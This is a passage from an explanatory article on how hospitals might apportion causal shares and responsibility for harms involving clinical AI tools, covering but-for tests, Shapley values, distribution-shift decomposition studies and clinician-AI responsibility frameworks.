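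Liu and colleagues leave open who should run an audit, since it requires clinical and computing skills that medical schools do not usually teach together, but they favour a joint effort by developers, hospital leaders and users. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Thomas and colleagues recommend that every root cause analysis examine whether a decision-support rule contributed to the event or could prevent another.

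The tests also differ greatly in the effort they take. If a hospital has saved the input and can still run the old model, a replay might take minutes, whereas a panel needs 20 clinicians. A hospital could reasonably replay every suspected incident and use panels only for the few in which a patient was seriously harmed and the clinician's reliance on the model is in dispute.

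## Can each cause's share be calculated?

A hospital that has run these tests on a single case may know that several causes each made a difference, but not how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to calculate these shares, usually with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. They have applied it to models that perform worse at a new hospital and to simulated patients whom a clinician and an AI treat together. The formula always gives an answer, but the answer depends on assumptions a hospital often cannot check.

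### But-for results count the same harm more than once

In the earlier example with eight combinations, the number of patients harmed rose from 8 to 100 when shift, overconfidence and anchoring were all present, an increase of 92. Removing shift alone lowers the number to 40, so shift accounts for 60 harms under the but-for test. Removing only overconfidence also lowers it to 40, so overconfidence accounts for 60 as well. Removing only anchoring lowers it to 20, so anchoring accounts for 80. These figures add up to 200, more than twice the 92 extra harms.

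Each figure is correct on its own. A hospital that fixed only the tool's calibration would prevent 60 harms. But many of the same patients would also escape harm if the hospital fixed the shift instead, so adding the figures counts those patients two or three times.

Adding up the harm that each failure does alone has the opposite problem, because it accounts for only 20 of the 92.

### Averaging over every order

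Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here it divides the harms among the three failures. The calculation adds the failures one at a time, records how many harms each one adds, and averages each failure's results over every possible order.

| Order of adding the failures | Shift adds | Overconfidence adds | Anchoring adds |
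|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, overconfidence, anchoring | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Shift, anchoring, overconfidence | 12 | 60 | 20 |
| Overconfidence, shift, anchoring | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Overconfidence, anchoring, shift | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Anchoring, shift, overconfidence | 24 | 60 | 8 |
| Anchoring, overconfidence, shift | 60 | 24 | 8 |
| Average | 30 | 24 | 38 |

In the fifth row, for example, anchoring raises the harms from 8 to 16, shift then raises them to 40, and overconfidence raises them to 100. The increases in every row add up to 92, so the averages do too.

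The method also gives a share of zero to a cause that never changes the result, and equal shares to two causes that always add the same amount. Each cause's share depends only on what that cause adds, and never falls when those additions grow. Young proved in 1985 that no other method has all these properties.

### What the shares conceal

The 92 extra harms can also be sorted by the failures required to produce them. Shift alone produces 12 and anchoring alone produces 8. Another 12 appear only when shift and anchoring occur together, 24 only when overconfidence and anchoring do, and 36 only when all three do. The Shapley value splits each of these joint amounts equally among the failures involved. Overconfidence therefore gets 12 of the 24 and 12 of the 36, for a total of 24 harms, although it produces none alone.

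Assigning half of a joint harm to the tool's overconfidence and half to the clinician's anchoring is a convention. The events in the clinic don't determine that split.

Shapley values also leave out what a hospital most needs to know, which is how many harms each fix would prevent. If three unrelated faults at a second hospital harmed 30, 24 and 38 patients, its Shapley values would be the same as in the example. But fixing the fault with a share of 24 would prevent 24 harms at the second hospital and 60 at the first.

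The shares also depend on how investigators list the causes. Suppose they split anchoring into the clinician's trust in the tool and a lack of time to check it, and assume that anchoring occurs only when both are present. With four causes, shift's share falls from 30 to 25 and overconfidence's from 24 to 17, while trust and lack of time get 25 each. The clinician's side now accounts for 50 harms instead of 38, although only the list has changed. Hospitals usually know more about their own staff than about a vendor's model, so they could easily divide the clinician's part more finely and inflate its share.

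### Dividing up a fall in a model's performance

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the Shapley value to explain why a model does worse in a new place. Their causes are mechanisms, meaning the processes that generate each part of the data. One mechanism might determine patients' ages, another their vital signs given their age, and another the risk of death given everything else. For any set of mechanisms:

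value of the set = performance if only those mechanisms change to the new hospital's − performance at the original hospital

With n mechanisms, the share of one mechanism d is:

share of d = (1 ÷ n) × sum over all sets S without d of [(value of S with d − value of S) ÷ number of such sets the same size as S]

This is the same average over orders as before, written in terms of sets.

No hospital has data for the mixtures that the formula needs, such as the new hospital's ages combined with the original hospital's risks. Zhang and colleagues create them by giving the original patients different weights:

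weight of a patient = product, over the mechanisms that change, of (probability at the new hospital ÷ probability at the original hospital)

Suppose that 20% of patients at the original hospital are over 75, and that the model is wrong for 30% of them and 10% of younger patients. Its overall error rate is 14%. At the new hospital, 40% of patients are over 75. To match that age mix, each older patient from the original hospital counts as two patients and each younger one as 0.75. The age difference alone raises the error rate to 18%.

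Now suppose that disease also looks different in the new hospital's older patients, so that the model is wrong for 40% of them. With the original mix of ages, that change would raise the error rate from 14% to 16%. Both changes together raise it by 8 points, to 22%. Age adds 4 points if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 5 points. The change in how disease looks gets the other 3.

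Researchers cannot look these ratios up when there are dozens of inputs, so Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

### Why the data alone are not enough

Reweighting works only if the two hospitals' patients overlap. If the original hospital had no patients over 90, there would be no one in that age group to reweight. If it had three, each might count as 50 people, and the result would depend on whether the model happened to be right about those three.

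The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, with every variable in it measured. Zhang and colleagues show why with two situations in which a model's error rises by exactly the same amount. In both, the model predicts an outcome by multiplying one input by a fixed number φ, and the average input and average outcome both move from μ₁ to μ₂. In each case:

rise in average squared error = (1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

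If φ is 0.5 and the average moves from 1 to 3, the rise is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the outcome causes the input, as when a severe infection raises a patient's lactate, the whole rise is due to infections becoming more severe. If the input causes the outcome, as when smoking causes lung disease, the whole rise is due to the change in smoking. It is generally impossible to tell from patient records which way the causation runs, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

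A doctor can do this easily for lactate and infection. Doing it for a model with hundreds of inputs is much harder, since many of them reflect what doctors suspected and ordered as well as the patient's condition.

### A result from intensive care

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They measured performance with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A lower score is better. Because earlier work had found only small drops in performance between these regions, they also removed some older patients from the training data to create a larger shift.

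The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in ages. The researchers then added more older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients or on both groups combined, because there were few Southern patients.

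The attribution pointed to a useful repair, which is a reasonable test of such a method but weaker evidence that 29.5% is the right figure. The researchers knew they had created an age shift, but not how much of the drop it caused, and the method attributed most of the drop to other mechanisms that nobody had manipulated. They also report some variability in the weights and call the work a proof of concept.

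### Methods that need less causal knowledge

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, sort the variables into baseline facts such as age, other inputs such as diagnoses, and the outcome. They then replace the original data with the new data in that order and record how much performance changes at each step. This method doesn't require a full causal graph.

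Using one fixed order is simpler than averaging over all orders, but the result depends on the order chosen. In the example of older patients, changing age first would give age 4 of the 8 points, while the Shapley value gives it 5.

After the baseline step, the method estimates how important each of the other inputs was by checking how well a change in that input would explain why the model got worse for some groups of patients and not others. An input whose supposed change explains little is given little importance, so the data can count against a poor guess about causes. The method also produces confidence intervals, which the method of Zhang and colleagues does not.

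Feng and colleagues applied the decomposition to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. At a large safety-net hospital, the model was right for 70% of patients in general but only 53% of those with heart failure. The researchers used 3,750 observations from each group. A simple comparison of averages showed differences between the groups in nearly every input. The decomposition attributed most of the drop in accuracy to patient mix, mainly to two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental illness or substance use in remission.

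The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. But even with thousands of observations, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more. The method also requires the two groups to overlap.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use tests instead of calculating shares. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether the model's performance has dropped unacceptably for any sizeable group of patients. If it has, SHIFT tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the drop. Experts decide beforehand how large the group and the drop must be to matter.

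The researchers used SHIFT on another readmission model, which had moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in one group that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. The leading explanation was the number of past emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once they corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a significant drop in accuracy due to changes in the inputs.

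This is the most convincing of these results, because the method led people to a fault they could confirm in another way. The method is weaker on small datasets, because SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, and a small hospital's data may rule out very little.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) also extends the approach of Zhang and colleagues, from models that classify a whole image to models that outline areas within it. The researchers studied models that outline damage in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. A model can score badly at a new hospital because the scanner differs or because the experts there draw the outlines differently. The researchers compared these two causes using data from 53 patients, four centres and seven experts.

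| What the researchers changed | Drop attributed to the experts' outlines | Drop attributed to the scans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In each row, the larger average is for the cause that the researchers deliberately changed. But the spread exceeds the average in every cell, so the result for any one pair of experts or centres could be very different from the average. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend checking the method on artificial data whose true shares are known.

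### When a clinician and an AI take turns

All of these studies explain average performance over groups of patients, and none includes a clinician's decisions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) instead analyse one course of treatment, using a simulator of sepsis in intensive care. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts it or gives a different one. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves earlier.

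In the case the researchers describe, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. They estimate that treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

To get this figure, they find a set of chance outcomes that fits everything recorded in the case. They then change the one decision and run the simulation from that point with the same chance outcomes. Many sets of chance outcomes fit the same record, so they repeat this 100 times and average the results.

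Overriding the AI could help in two ways. It could improve the patient's condition directly, and it could lead the clinician and the AI to make different decisions later. The researchers separate these effects with an artificial version of the case. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Likelihood of success |
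|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0% |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 37.4% |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 82% |

The later decisions account for 37.4 of the 82 points, or 45.6% of the effect. The other 44.6 points, or 54.4%, came through the patient's state.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the effect that ran through later decisions into a share for the clinician and a share for the AI. They cannot measure each one's effect separately and add the two, because the separate effects differed from the combined effect by as much as 95% across 8,728 alternative decisions in failed simulations. In the step-10 case, their figures imply that the AI's later recommendations accounted for 26.5% of the whole effect and the clinician's later choices for 19.1%.

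The split between decisions and the patient's state also depends on the order of the calculation. The researchers change the later decisions first and the patient's state second, but they show in another simulation that measuring the patient's part first can give a different amount.

### More trust, smaller share

The simulator has a setting for how much the clinician trusts the AI. The higher this trust is, the less often the clinician overrides a recommendation. As trust rises, the AI's share rises and the share that runs through the clinician's later choices falls, reaching zero when the clinician always accepts the AI's advice.

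The arithmetic makes sense, because a clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice does not alter the outcome. But many people would consider that clinician more at fault for failing to check the advice. Using these shares to measure blame would assign the least blame to the most over-reliant clinicians.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that the clinician's response matters even when trust is fairly high. The researchers looked at patients who died and searched for alternative AI recommendations that would very probably have saved them. With trust set at 0.6, close to 40% of these recommendations would have worked largely because of how the clinician responded. An investigator who asked only whether a different recommendation would have saved the patient could conclude that the AI chose the wrong treatment,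 even though its advice mattered mainly through its effect on what the clinician did.

### Two explanations that fit the same records

Suppose that half of the patients given drug A recover and half die, and that the same is true of drug B. A patient has died on A. If the same patients would recover on either drug, B would not have helped. But if the patients who recover on A are exactly those who would die on B, then B would certainly have saved this patient. Both explanations fit the records, and even a randomised trial could not tell them apart, because it cannot show how the same patient would have done on the other drug.

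Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that their own measure has this problem. To get a single answer, they add an assumption called noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and better luck never leads to a worse value, whatever came before. In the two-drug example, this rules out the second explanation, because a patient lucky enough to recover on one drug would recover on the other too.

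The assumption may be reasonable for some treatments, but it is hard to defend for drugs that suit different patients. In a simple simulation with known answers, the researchers found that assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. Small mistakes about how the participants behave reduced accuracy less. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest calculating a range of possible answers instead of one number.

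The simulated clinician is also much simpler than a real one. It uses one trust setting for every patient, while a real doctor may trust a tool's advice on antibiotics but doubt its advice on ventilation, or trust the tool more at four in the morning.

### From causal share to responsibility

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest how a review might use their split to assign blame. A clinician can reasonably be expected to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond later. If reviewers leave out the 26.5% that ran through the AI, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

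That figure depends on a judgement about what the clinician should have known, which the calculation does not supply. It also leaves out the AI's part in the original mistake. The AI had recommended ventilation at step 10, but the analysis covers only what would have happened if the clinician had acted differently. Repeating the analysis with a different AI recommendation could give very different shares.

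In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They argue that responsibility should depend on what each party ought to have known and done. They consider a system in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. They call an error avoidable if the human working alone would have been right, and inevitable if the human would also have been wrong.

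They tested the scheme on chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a stronger image-reading model standing in for the doctor and a weaker one as the AI.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Under a but-for test, the missing flags would count as a cause of only the 73 avoidable errors, since the stand-in doctor would have got the other 83 wrong anyway. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and its designers responsible for those 83 as well, because an AI that is likely to be wrong should ask for help even if the help turns out to be useless. They therefore assign responsibility for more than half of the 158 errors to parties whose failure to flag them made no difference to the result.

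This is a defensible view of responsibility, and it treats overconfidence as a fault in its own right, but it handles over-reliance badly. Suppose the AI flags a case, and a doctor who would have been right alone adopts its wrong answer. The error is avoidable by the definition above, so the scheme assigns it to the AI and the designers, and none of it to the doctor. The X-ray test could not reveal this problem because the stand-in doctor was a computer model that did not defer to the AI.

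Other definitions can give opposite verdicts. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a person as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. If a doctor signs a prescription for daily methotrexate on a language model's advice, the doctor is responsible, because refusing to sign would have stopped the prescription. The model is not responsible, because the doctor could have ignored any warning it gave. Perhaps nobody is responsible for a death from sepsis, since even prompt antibiotics sometimes fail.

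*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how an uncertain outcome would change if a participant had acted differently. This approach suits medicine better, although the paper's example is a trade-off between travel time and collisions rather than a medical case.

Clinicians assign blame in yet another way. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians to divide liability among five parties after an AI agent issued a prescription. In some scenarios, the agent had stated its confidence and requested a review, and the clinician had agreed with it. Respondents held that clinician less responsible when the agent's stated confidence was high than when it was low. An overconfident tool could therefore make a harmful error more likely and also reduce the blame on the clinician who accepted it.

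### Could a hospital use these calculations now?

A hospital with thousands of records from before and after a change could already use the methods for performance drops, as long as it treats the result as a lead to investigate. The way Singh and colleagues found the extraction fault is a good model, because their test narrowed the search and someone then checked the data.

Calculating shares for a single incident is much further off. In the example with 92 extra harms, all eight results are known only because they are invented. A hospital where all three failures are present can observe just one of them, the 100 harms, and has to estimate the rest. Those estimates can change the shares dramatically. Suppose that anchored clinicians accept doubtful-looking advice 40% of the time instead of 10%, which the small study of blood cell images makes plausible. The extra harms rise from 92 to 104,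 and the shares become:

| Failure | Share if they accept 10% | Share if they accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 33% | 36% |
| Overconfidence | 26% | 9% |
| Anchoring | 41% | 55% |

Overconfidence's calculated share can fall by almost two-thirds depending on the value of one number that hospitals have not measured, so a panel that reported 26% would overstate how much it knew.

Better records would help with some of this. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system, Decision2Care, that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. Reviewers can go through a missed diagnosis step by step, and can remove a test result from the chart to see whether the system relied on it. This would spare them from guessing what the AI would have recommended with different information, but they would still have to guess what the clinician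 would have done and how the patient would have responded. The researchers have so far evaluated the system only on past cases.

A panel can describe how causes combined without giving percentages, as in the reviews that Mui and colleagues propose. In the example with 92 extra harms, a panel could report that fixing either the shift or the overconfidence alone would prevent about 60 harms, that fixing the anchoring alone would prevent about 80, and that these benefits overlap. It could also give a range for each number. A hospital with money for only one repair would learn more from these estimates than from shares of 30, 24 and 38.
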